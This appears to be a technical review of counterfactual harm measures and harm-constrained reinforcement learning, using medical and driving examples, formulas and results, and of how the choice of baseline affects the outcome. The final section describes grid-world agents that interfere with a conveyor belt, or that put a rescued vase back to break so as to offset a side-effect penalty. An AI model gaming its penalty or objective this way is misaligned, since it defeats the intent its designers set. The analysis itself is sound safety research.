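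Gelman and Mikhaeil also argued that such preferences violate the standard axioms of rational choice, which include transitivity: anyone who prefers B to A and C to B must prefer C to A. Koch and colleagues prove that the preferences satisfy the axioms if they are defined over both what happened and what would have happened. The preferences can therefore be consistent, but people can still disagree about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

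Mueller and Pearl argue that the distinction matters to patients. Suppose 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may change nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, they expect everyone to accept it in the first case, but only those in severe pain to accept it in the second.

However, a patient who can't tell how she would respond has a 10% chance of dying whether or not she takes the drug. If she cares only about survival and pain, she should always take it. Her choice can differ only if she minds being killed by the drug more than dying of the disease, or if she has evidence about her own response. Mueller and Pearl mention evidence of this kind, such as a relative who took the drug and recovered, but an interventionist could treat it as one more known feature about her.

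### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, argue that minimising harm can lead to contradictory rankings when there are more than two treatments. Their invented example concerns patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes and use the rank as the utility:

| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
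|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cured, with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cured, without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Expected utility | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Their rule is to switch treatments if at least as many patients benefit as are harmed. Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if she develops resistant tuberculosis and her infection would otherwise have stayed latent. Half of patients develop resistant tuberculosis, but up to a sixth of all patients could be people who develop it and would have died untreated, so they are better off. The share harmed is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2. Everyone else benefits, so the rule favours strong antibiotics.

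Weak antibiotics do worse than strong ones only for patients whom the strong ones would cure and the weak ones would not. That share is again between 1/3 and 1/2, so the rule favours switching to weak antibiotics. But weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment, so the rule then favours going back to no treatment, which completes a cycle. The cycle doesn't depend on the unknown relation between a patient's outcomes under different treatments, except that at one extreme the first two comparisons become ties.

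The options form a circle only if the default changes. If the default is always no treatment, each option has a single score, the share of patients who benefit minus the share harmed, so the options can be ranked consistently. No treatment scores zero, strong antibiotics score between 0 and 1/3, and weak ones score between −2/3 and −1/3. But the top option depends on the default. Apart from ties, strong antibiotics score highest when the default is no treatment, weak antibiotics when it is strong ones, and no treatment when it is weak ones. A hospital that made each top option its new standard of care would return to its original standard after three changes. Koch and colleagues generalize this distinction: comparisons can violate transitivity when they depend on which options are available, but not when the context is fixed.

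The rule also counts harms regardless of their size. Sawant and Stensrud point out that it gives escaping death the same weight as escaping mild side effects. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues accounts for size, which is enough to prevent a circle even if the default changes after every step. The penalty can only count against a switch, so any switch that raises harm-penalised utility also raises expected utility, and no series of such switches can return to its starting point. In the tuberculosis example, all three options have the same expected utility, so any positive $\lambda$ favours keeping the treatment already in use.

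Sawant and Stensrud recommend interventionist harm instead, which ranks the treatments by expected utility and so can't produce a circle. The ranking depends on the utilities. When they give the six outcomes values of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. With values of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

### Estimating harm with an assumed correlation

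If data cannot determine how a patient's two outcomes are related, one can assume a relation and see how much the answer depends on it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) does this for treatments that a doctor chooses repeatedly. It starts with four imaginary patients, who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each point it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 29, but it also lowers the *harm rate*, the share of decisions that harm a patient, from 1/2 to 1/4.

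The imaginary patients' outcomes are all known. For real patients, Li and colleagues assume that the outcomes of action $a$ and a reference action $a'$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. For patients in state $x$, the harm rate is then

$$HR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the average outcome of each action, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are the standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recorded data are enough to estimate everything except $\rho$, provided they include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and its outcome.

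The harm rate can depend heavily on the assumed correlation. Suppose a treatment improves the average outcome by 1, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 with or without it. The harm rate is 31% if $\rho = -1$, 24% if $\rho = 0$, 16% if $\rho = 0.5$, about 1% if $\rho = 0.9$, and zero if $\rho = 1$, because the treatment then helps everyone equally. A positive correlation is often plausible, because healthier patients tend to do better on any treatment, but no trial can confirm its value.

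To train a policy, Li and colleagues subtract $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome. They then apply fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that repeatedly estimates the total future score of each action in each state. $\beta$ represents harm aversion, but the penalty depends on how often harm occurs and ignores its size, though they also give a version that penalises size. Both versions compare only the immediate outcomes of two actions at one moment. If a treatment makes a patient's later condition worse than the reference action would have, that loss lowers her later outcomes but does not count as harm.

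Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly measurements and four possible drug combinations. One combination served as the reference. A policy trained without the penalty had an average outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. The recorded treatment choices scored about 3.3, with a harm rate of 38%. With the penalty, the outcome scores and harm rates were:

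| Assumed correlation | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.32, 12.2% | 5.11, 8.1% | 5.10, 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.32, 12.6% | 5.09, 10.9% | 4.90, 6.5% |
| 1 | 5.70, 13.0% | 5.25, 11.3% | 5.07, 7.7% |

Across these settings, the penalty cut the estimated harm rate by between half and three quarters and lowered the outcome score by 6% to 19%. However, Li and colleagues report the same harm rates, to three decimal places, for the unpenalised policy and the recorded choices at all three correlations. Those rates should change with $\rho$ because the formula depends on it, so some of the reductions may be based on rates that are not comparable. They also use the same assumed formula to train the policy and to measure its harm, so the results do not test whether the estimate is right.

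### When both outcomes can be computed

A simulator removes the need to guess the correlation, because it can replay the learner's drive with the default policy in control. Dawid and Senn themselves accept that both outcomes are knowable in a deterministic system that people fully understand.

Whether switching guns harms anyone still depends on how the programmer uses random numbers. Suppose a simulator of the two guns draws one number between 0 and 1 for each player. The old gun kills if the number is below 1/6 and the new one if it is below 1/7. Anyone who dies with the new gun would also have died with the old one, so switching harms nobody. If the simulator instead draws a separate number for each gun, 5 in 42 players die with the new gun but would have lived with the old one. Both simulators reproduce the correct death rates, so we could not use records of real games to determine which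 is right.

Replaying road friction for the default policy has a clear physical meaning, because the road is equally slippery whichever policy controls the car. Other drivers' reactions are harder to replay because they depend partly on what the car does, so the programmer must decide which parts of their behaviour stay the same.

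## Training a controller to do no harm relative to a default policy

Vaskov and colleagues built a training method on such replays, in which a simulator runs the default policy on the same road the learner has just driven. They tested three constraints, which differ in how much they average before comparing the two policies. One compares the policies' averages over all trips, another compares their averages at every state the learner visits, and the strictest compares the policies road by road.

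### From one average to many

The loosest constraint, the relative requirement from the first section, is that the learner's average worst violation may not exceed the default's. A learner could meet it and still crash on half its trips, because swerving clear from 30 metres would offset avoidable crashes from 50 metres in the average.

The next constraint makes the comparison separately at each state. Let $v^{\pi}_t = \max_{\tau>t}\gamma^{\tau-t}g(s_\tau)$ be the largest discounted violation still to come if the learner keeps driving after step $t$, and let $v^{\mu}_t$ be the same quantity if the default takes over at that point. Vaskov and colleagues define the *clipped conditional average treatment effect* as

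$$\mathrm{CCATE}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[v^{\pi}_t \mid s_t] - \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[v^{\mu}_t \mid s_t]\big),$$

and require $\mathbb{E}[\max_t \gamma^t\,\mathrm{CCATE}(s_t)] \le 0$. The "treatment" is leaving the learner in control instead of handing over to the default. The clipping at zero serves the same purpose as in the loosest constraint.

The careless driver fails this constraint. From 50 metres it hits the wall at 8 m/s, whereas braking would have stopped the car in time, so the effect at the start of the trip is 8 m/s. From 30 metres it swerves clear, and the effect at the start is −10 m/s. But once the car has passed the wall, neither driver would hit anything, so the effect is zero, which is then the largest effect on that trip. The good trips therefore no longer offset the bad ones, and the average over trips is 4 m/s.

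### Dry or icy

The treatment effect still averages over anything the state leaves out. Suppose a road is dry or icy with equal probability and the car cannot tell which. The default policy copes well on the dry road and badly on ice, while the learner has a moderate violation on both:

| Road | Default's violation | Learner's violation | Harm done by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
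| Icy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average violations are equal, so the learner satisfies the loosest constraint. It also satisfies the treatment-effect constraint, because $1 - \max(0, 1) = 0$. But on every dry road it causes a violation that the default would have avoided.

Looking only at the worst cases doesn't help. *Conditional value at risk*, a common risk measure, is the average over some worst share of outcomes. In the worst half of cases, the default's violation is 2 and the learner's is 1, so the learner looks safer by this measure. Vaskov and colleagues note more generally that averages within the worst cases can hide harm just as averages over all cases can.

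Their third constraint therefore uses counterfactual harm, which they adapt from the single-decision formula of Richens and colleagues:

$$H(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\; v^{\pi}_t - \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[v^{\mu}_t \mid \text{what the learner's drive shows about the noise}]\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The constraint is $\mathbb{E}[\max_t \gamma^t H(s_t)] = 0$. If the simulator reveals the friction, the inner expectation is the default's actual result on that road, and the outer maximum discards the learner's advantage on ice before averaging. The learner's expected harm is 0.5, so the learner violates the constraint.

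Someone could still reasonably want this learner. If damage grows with the square of the violation, the default does 2 units of damage on average and the learner only 1. The harm constraint rules the learner out because making the icy crashes milder doesn't count in the learner's favor. As with the new gun and the new antidote, the dispute is over whether causing one injury is worse than failing to prevent another.

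The result also depends on how well the friction is known. The formula averages over any remaining uncertainty about the default's result and then clips, whereas the original formula from Richens and colleagues clips first. Suppose that after watching the learner's drive, an observer assigns probability $q$, at least one half, to the true condition of the road. On a dry road the default's expected violation is then $2(1-q)$ and the learner's harm is $2q-1$. On ice the harm is zero, so the expected harm is $q - 0.5$. This is 0.5 if the drive reveals the road's condition with certainty ($q = 1$). If the drive reveals nothing ($q = 0.5$), it is zero, and the harm constraint misses the harm, as the other two constraints do. The original formula gives 0.5 for any $q$.

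If the car could sense friction, however, friction would be part of the state. The treatment effect would then compare the two policies separately on dry roads and on ice, so it would also detect the harm.

### Who led the car into danger

Both of the stricter constraints compare the learner with what the default would do from the learner's current state, not only from the start of the trip. On the middle road of the first section, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the learner starts 50 metres from the wall, does nothing until 30 metres, then brakes fully and hits the wall at 10 m/s. If the default took over at 30 metres, the car would still hit the wall at 10 m/s, so the harm measured there is zero. The default could have stopped the car in time from 50 metres, so the harm measured there is 10 m/s. The constraint uses the largest value on the trip, 10 m/s.

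If another trip begins at 30 metres and the learner brakes at once, the crash is identical but the harm is zero throughout. Vaskov and colleagues wanted this distinction. Penalising the second crash would not teach the learner to avoid it by braking, and this kind of penalty makes the multiplier grow without limit. The comparison must extend far enough into the future to work, because several steps can pass between the mistake and the collision.

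### Replaying the noise

Training proceeds in rounds. In the rover experiment, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner drives for 24 steps in each of 3,000 copies of the simulator. The program stores every state, action, reward and constraint value, along with the noise.
2. At each state the learner visited, the program starts a second simulation from that state with the default policy in control. It feeds in the recorded noise for five steps.
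3. From these five steps and an estimate of what would follow, it computes the default's largest violation.
4. It estimates the learner's largest violation in the same way, subtracts the default's, and sets negative results to zero. Working backwards through the 24 steps, it keeps the largest discounted harm from each state onwards.
5. It updates the policy and the multiplier.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the replay in step 2 is useful because both drives have the same random events, so any difference between them must come from the change of action. The method it describes uses replays to find which early move decided the outcome of an Atari game, whereas here they show which move caused a crash.

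Each step in the rover simulation lasts half a second, so the replay covers 2.5 seconds. On the most slippery road, with deceleration of about 3 m/s², full braking takes off about 7.5 m/s in that time. For anything slower to develop, the program relies on a *critic*, a neural network that learns to predict the default's largest future violation from a given state. If $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction and $\tilde s_0, \dots, \tilde s_N$ are the replayed states, the estimate works backwards from $\hat V(\tilde s_N) = V(\tilde s_N)$ by

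$$\hat V(\tilde s_k) = \max\Big\{ g(\tilde s_k),\; \gamma\big(\lambda \hat V(\tilde s_{k+1}) + (1-\lambda) V(\tilde s_{k+1})\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to harm aversion. For example, consider a two-step replay with no discounting and $\lambda = 0.5$. The constraint function is −20 at the first state and −10 at the second, so neither state violates the constraint. The critic predicts a violation of 2 from the second state and 4 from the last. The estimate for the second state is $\max(-10, 4) = 4$, and the estimate for the first is $\max(-20,\; 0.5\cdot4 + 0.5\cdot2) = 3$.

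A weight near 1 makes the estimate follow the replay, which has the same friction and disturbances the learner encountered. A weight of zero uses one replayed step and then the critic, which has learned from many roads and predicts an average over conditions the state doesn't show. The road-by-road comparison is therefore exact only for violations that occur within the replay. For later violations, the critic reintroduces some of the averaging that hid the dry-road crashes.

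### Updating the policy

Vaskov and colleagues update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and keeps each change small. Leaving out the terms that keep it small, the update maximises the average of

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\Big(\hat A_r - w\,\big(\hat V_H - V_H\big)\Big)$$

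over the recorded steps, plus a small bonus for keeping the actions varied. $\hat A_r$ is how much more reward the action brought than expected, $\hat V_H$ is the harm from step 4, $V_H$ is the harm that another critic had predicted, and $w$ is the multiplier. If an action brings 2 more units of reward than expected and 0.5 more units of harm, the bracket is 0.5 when $w = 3$, and the action becomes more likely. When $w = 5$ the bracket is −0.5, and the action becomes less likely.

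A solution always exists, because a learner that copied the default would do no harm. But harm is never negative and its limit is zero, so the usual update can never lower the multiplier. During training, the learner's actions are drawn at random around a preferred value, and some will do a little harm however good the policy is. The multiplier can therefore keep rising even though a solution exists. Vaskov and colleagues also sped up the multiplier's adjustment as training went on. If a policy deteriorated towards the end of training, they went back to the saved version with the fewest violations.

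### The rover and the tractor-trailer

The rover has to follow a U-shaped corridor and stop within half a metre of a goal. It receives noisy readings of its state and of the friction, and further noise affects its commands and the road. The constraint applies to its distance from the outer boundary and the obstacle in the middle.

In the other task, a tractor has to park a trailer in one of various spots. The trailers' wheelbases vary at random, and the controller cannot observe them. It senses its surroundings by measuring distances to nearby obstacles, again with noise. The default policy brakes at full strength and keeps the steering fixed. When the vehicle hits something, the program multiplies the depth of the collision by $1 + v^2/2$, where $v$ is the speed in m/s, so faster impacts count for more, with a factor of 9 at 4 m/s.

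Vaskov and colleagues trained ten versions of each controller with the same settings, tuned for the group as a whole. Four versions use absolute limits and start every training run from a safe state, usually a standstill. Two of these four come from earlier work and limit totals over the run. The other six use the constraints relative to the default and also start training from dangerous states. Each of the three relative constraints has two forms, one that limits the size of the violation or harm and one that limits its probability.

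The test used 20,000 runs in each environment. Half of the rover's starts and 22% of the tractor-trailer's were outside the default's viability kernel, meaning the default policy would have hit something. *Recall* is the share of starts inside the kernel from which the learner also avoids every violation. *Success* is the share of those starts from which it reaches the goal safely. *Harm* is the probability that the learner does worse than the default.

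| Constraint used in training | Rover: recall, success, harm | Tractor-trailer: recall, success, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of unsafe steps | 96%, 95%, 6% | 93%, 90%, 18% |
| Total violation | 93%, 93%, 9% | 90%, 89%, 20% |
| Largest violation | 93%, 92%, 10% | 91%, 90%, 18% |
| Probability of violation | 96%, 96%, 5% | 94%, 91%, 16% |
| Average violation relative to default | 96%, 96%, 6% | 80%, 79%, 23% |
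| Probability of violation relative to default | 97%, 97%, 4% | 93%, 92%, 19% |
| Clipped treatment effect, size | 97%, 97%, 5% | 92%, 90%, 14% |
| Clipped treatment effect, probability | 98%, 89%, 3% | 93%, 92%, 18% |
| Counterfactual harm, size | 96%, 96%, 5% | 94%, 93%, 11% |
| Counterfactual harm, probability | 99%, 99%, 2% | 93%, 93%, 17% |

A version of counterfactual harm performed best in each environment. On the rover, limiting the probability of harm cut violations from viable starts to about 1%, compared with 3% or 4% for most of the others. In the parking task, limiting the size of harm cut the harm rate to 11%, compared with 14% for the next best version. This version's collisions were also less severe than those of any other, including the controller with an absolute limit on the probability of violation, which had the same recall of 94%.

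The learner with the loosest relative constraint performed worst in the parking task. Vaskov and colleagues report that it satisfied its constraint but still had a safety violation from one in five of the starts where braking would have been safe.

The advantage of harm over the treatment effect is less clear. When both limit size, they perform about equally on the rover, and harm does better only in the parking task. This fits the icy-road example, since the rover gets a reading of the friction while the trailer's wheelbase is hidden. But two environments are too few to establish the reason. The published results also give one figure per method, without the spread between training runs, so differences of one or two percentage points may mean little.

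The extra computation was modest. The rover program replays five steps under the default policy for each of the roughly one billion steps the learner drives in training. This made training only 5% longer, including the time for the additional critics. For the tractor-trailer, with four replayed steps for each step driven, training took 25% longer. Vaskov and colleagues warn that the extra computation could be considerable if the simulator is slow or the replay has to be long.

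### Limiting how often or how much

In principle, limiting the probability of harm to zero is the same constraint as limiting its average size to zero, because each is zero only when no harm ever occurs. In training, however, the two give different results. The version that limits probability did better on the rover, but in the parking task it caused harm in 17% of runs, compared with 11% for the version that limits average size.

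Vaskov and colleagues trace this to the impact-speed factor. If a collision is unavoidable, the default brakes as hard as possible, and the learner does zero harm only if it brakes exactly as hard. Braking even slightly less makes the impact faster, which counts as a full case of harm. A policy that draws its braking from a bell curve almost never brakes at exactly the maximum, so nearly every attempt counts equally as harm, whether it brakes at 95% of full strength or not at all. A limit on the size of the harm gives partial credit for braking harder. On the rover, where impact speed doesn't count, zero harm is easier to reach because the learner can steer towards the middle of the corridor.

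The test results support this explanation, assuming the harm rate covers all starts, as seems likely from the figures. For the version that limits probability, violations occur in 7% of the 78% of starts that are viable, which accounts for about 5.5 of the 17 percentage points of harm. The remaining 11.5 points come from the 22% of starts where the default also crashes, so the learner made matters worse in roughly half of those. For the version that limits size, the same calculation gives a little under a third.

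The best-performing policy still caused harm in one run out of nine, although its constraint allowed none. The constraint guides training, but the method does not guarantee that the trained controller satisfies it.

### Without a known simulator

The replay needs a program that can start from any state the learner reaches and whose noise can be fully observed. Neither condition holds on real roads, and models that fit the same records can give different results for what would have happened, as the two gun simulators did.

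*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates how far such models can disagree. In one of its three-state examples, a system was seen moving from state 0 to state 1. The question is where the system would have gone if it had started that step in state 1 instead. From state 1, it normally goes to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Depending on the causal model, the counterfactual probability of either destination can be anything from 0 to 1. A popular model called Gumbel-max gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2.

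Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions. The first is that, in the imagined case, the outcome that occurred is at least as likely as it would normally be, and any outcome that was possible but didn't occur is no more likely than normal. The second, *counterfactual stability*, lets the outcome change only if the new situation favours some other outcome more strongly than the observed one. In the example, both probabilities then return to their normal values of 0.4 and 0.6. These assumptions are plausible, but they can't be tested with transition data. Lally and colleagues then choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over the remaining models. A harm constraint could likewise use the worst harm compatible with the data, though this bound may be too loose to be useful over many steps.

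Li and colleagues' method for recorded data avoids simulation by assuming a correlation between outcomes. They extend it from a fixed reference action to a reference policy, so that it compares each action with what the old policy would have done in the same state. They also show that their penalty corresponds to a cap on the total harm rate. Unlike the zero in the simulator-based constraint, this cap can be positive, which allows some harm in exchange for better outcomes.

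### More than one vehicle

Vaskov and colleagues tested single vehicles among passive obstacles. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also replays other drivers' reactions, in simulated traffic where copies of one policy drive the cars. It keeps the other drivers' styles and random draws fixed but lets their actions change. At each step, each driver has one random number between 0 and 1, which selects an action from that driver's current probabilities. Suppose a neighbour normally brakes if the number is below 0.3, but brakes if it is below 0.6 when the car beside it pushes in. A draw of 0.2 makes the neighbour brake in both versions of the trip, while a draw of 0.5 makes it brake only in the version where the car pushes in.

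Their purpose is to repair failures, most of which are cars that wait too long and run out of time. The program goes back to an earlier state and tries again in a more cautious or more aggressive style. It keeps the new attempt only if the car completes its task safely and no other vehicle is worse off than before. A vehicle is worse off if it has a collision or leaves the road when it previously would not have, or does so earlier. The attempt must then pass again with fresh random numbers before the policy learns to imitate it. After 1% more training, the policy achieved the best scores so far on BehaviorBench, a driving benchmark.

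Like the harm constraint, this check compares outcomes vehicle by vehicle, so sparing one neighbour does not make up for hitting another. However, it uses the policy's own previous drive as the standard instead of a trusted default, and a neighbour who would have crashed anyway may crash again.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) applies a similar idea to several learning cars that merge onto a motorway among human-driven ones. For every action a car could take, a model generates eight possible futures, using the same random noise for each action. The action's risk $\rho(a)$ to each vehicle is the average cost of the two worst futures. A car's responsibility is the extra risk its actual action brings compared with a reference policy, counted as zero for any vehicle whose risk the action reduces. Cars with more responsibility must make larger corrections in the next update.

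This measure takes the worst futures for each action before it compares them. In the dry-or-icy example it would show no excess risk, because the default's worst outcome is a violation of 2 and the learner's is 1.

The reference policy also doesn't have to be designed by hand. Teng and colleagues derive it from the cars' current policy by multiplying each action's probability by $e^{-\rho(a)}$ and rescaling, so that riskier actions become less likely. Suppose a car can brake, with risk 0, or push in, with risk 2. If it currently does each half the time, the reference brakes 88% of the time and has an average risk of 0.24, so pushing in has an excess risk of 1.76. If the car instead brakes only 1% of the time, the reference brakes 7% of the time, and the excess risk of pushing in drops to 0.14. Because this reference depends on the current policy, a risky action can have little excess risk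 if the car already takes it often, which would not happen with a fixed default.

In the densest simulated traffic, every car merged without a collision in 31% of test runs, compared with 19% for the best competing method. The crash rate was 56% lower than the lowest competing rate. These results are for the whole system, which also rewards cars for helping one another.

Vaskov and colleagues designed both of their default policies by hand and left learned defaults to future work. A poor default weakens the constraint. The researchers explained how their constraints could work with shields, which block unsafe actions directly, but did not compare their method against any. They preferred penalties to shields because a crash in a simulator does no damage, and a learner that is free to crash can explore more widely.

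## Choosing the baseline and what goes wrong with a bad one

In Richens and colleagues' account, a researcher must choose a default before measuring harm, just as they must choose what to compare a drug with before measuring its effect. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, but they work through clinical cases in which the situation implies one. Several of these cases use the two treatments from the earlier example, where treatment 1 never harms anyone relative to no treatment and treatment 2 kills patients with an allergy.

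If a patient dies after treatment 1, someone who asks whether the treatment harmed her is usually comparing it with no treatment. The answer is then no, because she would have died without it too. If a doctor gives no treatment when clinical guidelines require treatment 1, the default is treatment 1 and the expected harm is positive. A bystander who gives no treatment has no duty of care, so the default is no treatment and the bystander does no harm.

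In the hardest case, a doctor follows guidelines that prescribe treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to it. If the guideline treatment is the default, the harm is zero because the doctor's action matches the default. Richens and colleagues treat the question as one about the drug, not the doctor's conduct, so they choose no treatment as the default.

With the survival model from the earlier example, one can calculate the harm for each combination. Each figure is the probability that a patient who died would have lived under the default:

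| The patient died after | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| treatment 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal mean only that an action is never worse than itself. Richens and colleagues stress that they do not claim the default is harmless. One could avoid choosing a default by taking the largest harm over all possible defaults, but they found this undesirable in every example they tried. In the table, the largest figure in each row is 0.8, so this method would give the same answer for all three deaths.

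The default must also account for anything that accompanies the action. Richens and colleagues imagine a drug trial in which the untreated patients receive additional care. Comparing the two groups directly would understate the drug's effect, so they recommend removing the effect of the extra care from the comparison.

### Candidates for a controller

Doing nothing is often a sensible default in medicine and for some machines. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a cleaning robot can safely do nothing, but a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, because the system may take over from a human when the car is already moving. They consider designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

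A car on a bend shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the bend has a radius of 100 metres, and a barrier runs 4 metres outside the car's path. The tyres can deliver 5 m/s² in any direction, as on the middle road of the first section. Following the bend requires a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R = 4$ m/s², so the car can get round safely. If it brakes fully in a straight line instead, it hits the barrier after about 29 metres, at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2\cdot5\cdot28.6} \approx 11$ m/s.

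If we measure a violation by the speed of impact, the three possible defaults give these results:

| Default | Default's impact | Harm if the learner hits the barrier at 10 m/s | Harm if the learner hits it at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on at constant speed | 20 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Brake fully without steering | 11 m/s | 0 | 4 m/s |
| Follow the road at constant speed | none | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |

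Any competent driver would have avoided both crashes. Under the first default, neither crash counts as harm, and under the second, only the faster crash does. A harm constraint based on the first default would therefore give the learner no incentive to steer.

A weak default can also hide smaller harms. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a car on a winding road. If the controller did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so a comparison with doing nothing never penalises the controller for spilling the coffee. They suggest following the road as a better default, but note that this is hard to define without referring to the task.

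An emergency manoeuvre is easier to specify. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) describe one for when something fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions its system can handle. The vehicle must slow to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. Braking at that limit from 20 m/s takes 50 metres. This manoeuvre can serve as a standard in an emergency, but it is little help in judging how well a car merges or overtakes, because it only brings the car to a stop.

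For ordinary operation, the controller already in service is a more informative baseline because its records show what would probably have happened without the new one. However, if the old controller regularly causes a certain kind of accident, that accident doesn't count as harm when the new controller causes it too. Using standard professional practice as the baseline has the same weakness, as in the example of the patient with the allergy.

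An incumbent controller shows what would have happened, while a professional standard shows what should have happened. In the comments on the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020), a reader suggested treating good and bad baselines differently. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default and is there to filter out effects the system did not cause. A court deciding whether a doctor was negligent, by contrast, needs a standard for what the doctor should have done.

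When no suitable controller exists, engineers must build one. Vaskov and colleagues list three ways to obtain a default policy: designing it by hand, computing it with reachability analysis, or training it to imitate recorded behaviour (behaviour cloning). Reachability analysis uses a model of the vehicle's motion to find the states from which a controller can stay safe, so it can produce a default policy with a known viability kernel if the model is accurate and has few variables.

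Behaviour cloning requires only recordings of good drivers. But good drivers rarely come close to a crash, so the recordings contain few examples of how to avoid one when it is close. A default cloned from them will be least reliable in dangerous states, where the harm comparison depends on it most.

### Baselines outside their usual conditions

On the bend, following the road at constant speed was the best of the three defaults. If rain lowers the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3, the tyres can provide only 3 m/s² of acceleration, which is too little for the car to follow the bend at 20 m/s. It drifts outwards and, if the bend is long enough, hits the barrier in just under three seconds, still travelling at 20 m/s. With full braking and no steering, the car now hits the barrier at about 15 m/s, so braking has become the better of these two defaults. A driver who slowed to 17 m/s before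 the bend would have got round safely.

The right baseline depends on the passengers as well as the road. One emergency formula in the EU rules uses a braking rate of 6 m/s² for a fully automated vehicle if its occupants wear seat belts, but only 2.4 m/s² if passengers are standing or unbelted and another vehicle cuts in. From 20 m/s, the stopping distances are 33 and 83 metres. Using a car's braking policy on a bus could injure standing passengers, but a policy gentle enough for them would be a weak standard for a car.

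An engineer could choose a different baseline for each set of conditions, and some systems keep several fallback policies. The controller then has to recognise which conditions apply, but friction is hard to sense before the tyres begin to slip. Testing a baseline only where it normally operates would miss this problem, because ten years without an accident on dry roads doesn't show how a controller will perform on ice.

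### When the comparison starts

The baseline can take over at the start of a trip or at any later state, and the two comparisons can give different results. Researchers have examined this choice most closely in work on *side effects*, which are changes to the surroundings that a task doesn't require, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

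$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the *baseline state*, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. One measure from Krakovna and colleagues is *relative reachability*,

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\big(0,\; R(s';x) - R(s;x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states and $R(s;x)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how easily the system can get from $s$ to $x$. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it brings a larger penalty than moving the vase.

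Three baseline states have been compared. The first is the state at the start of the run. The second, *inaction*, is the state that would exist if the system had done nothing since the start. The third, *stepwise inaction*, is the state that would exist if the system had skipped only its last action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the system has to reach a goal nearby. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state. A system that compares the present with the starting state therefore has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. They call this behaviour *interference*.

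In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the system earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the inaction baseline. The system can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty, which is known as *offsetting*.

The table gives results for relative reachability with discounting, which treats distant states as harder to reach. A score of 1 means the best behaviour and 0 means interference or offsetting:

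| Baseline state | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | high |
| Inaction | high | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | high | high |

In each world, one of the baselines made the system behave worse than it did with no penalty at all.

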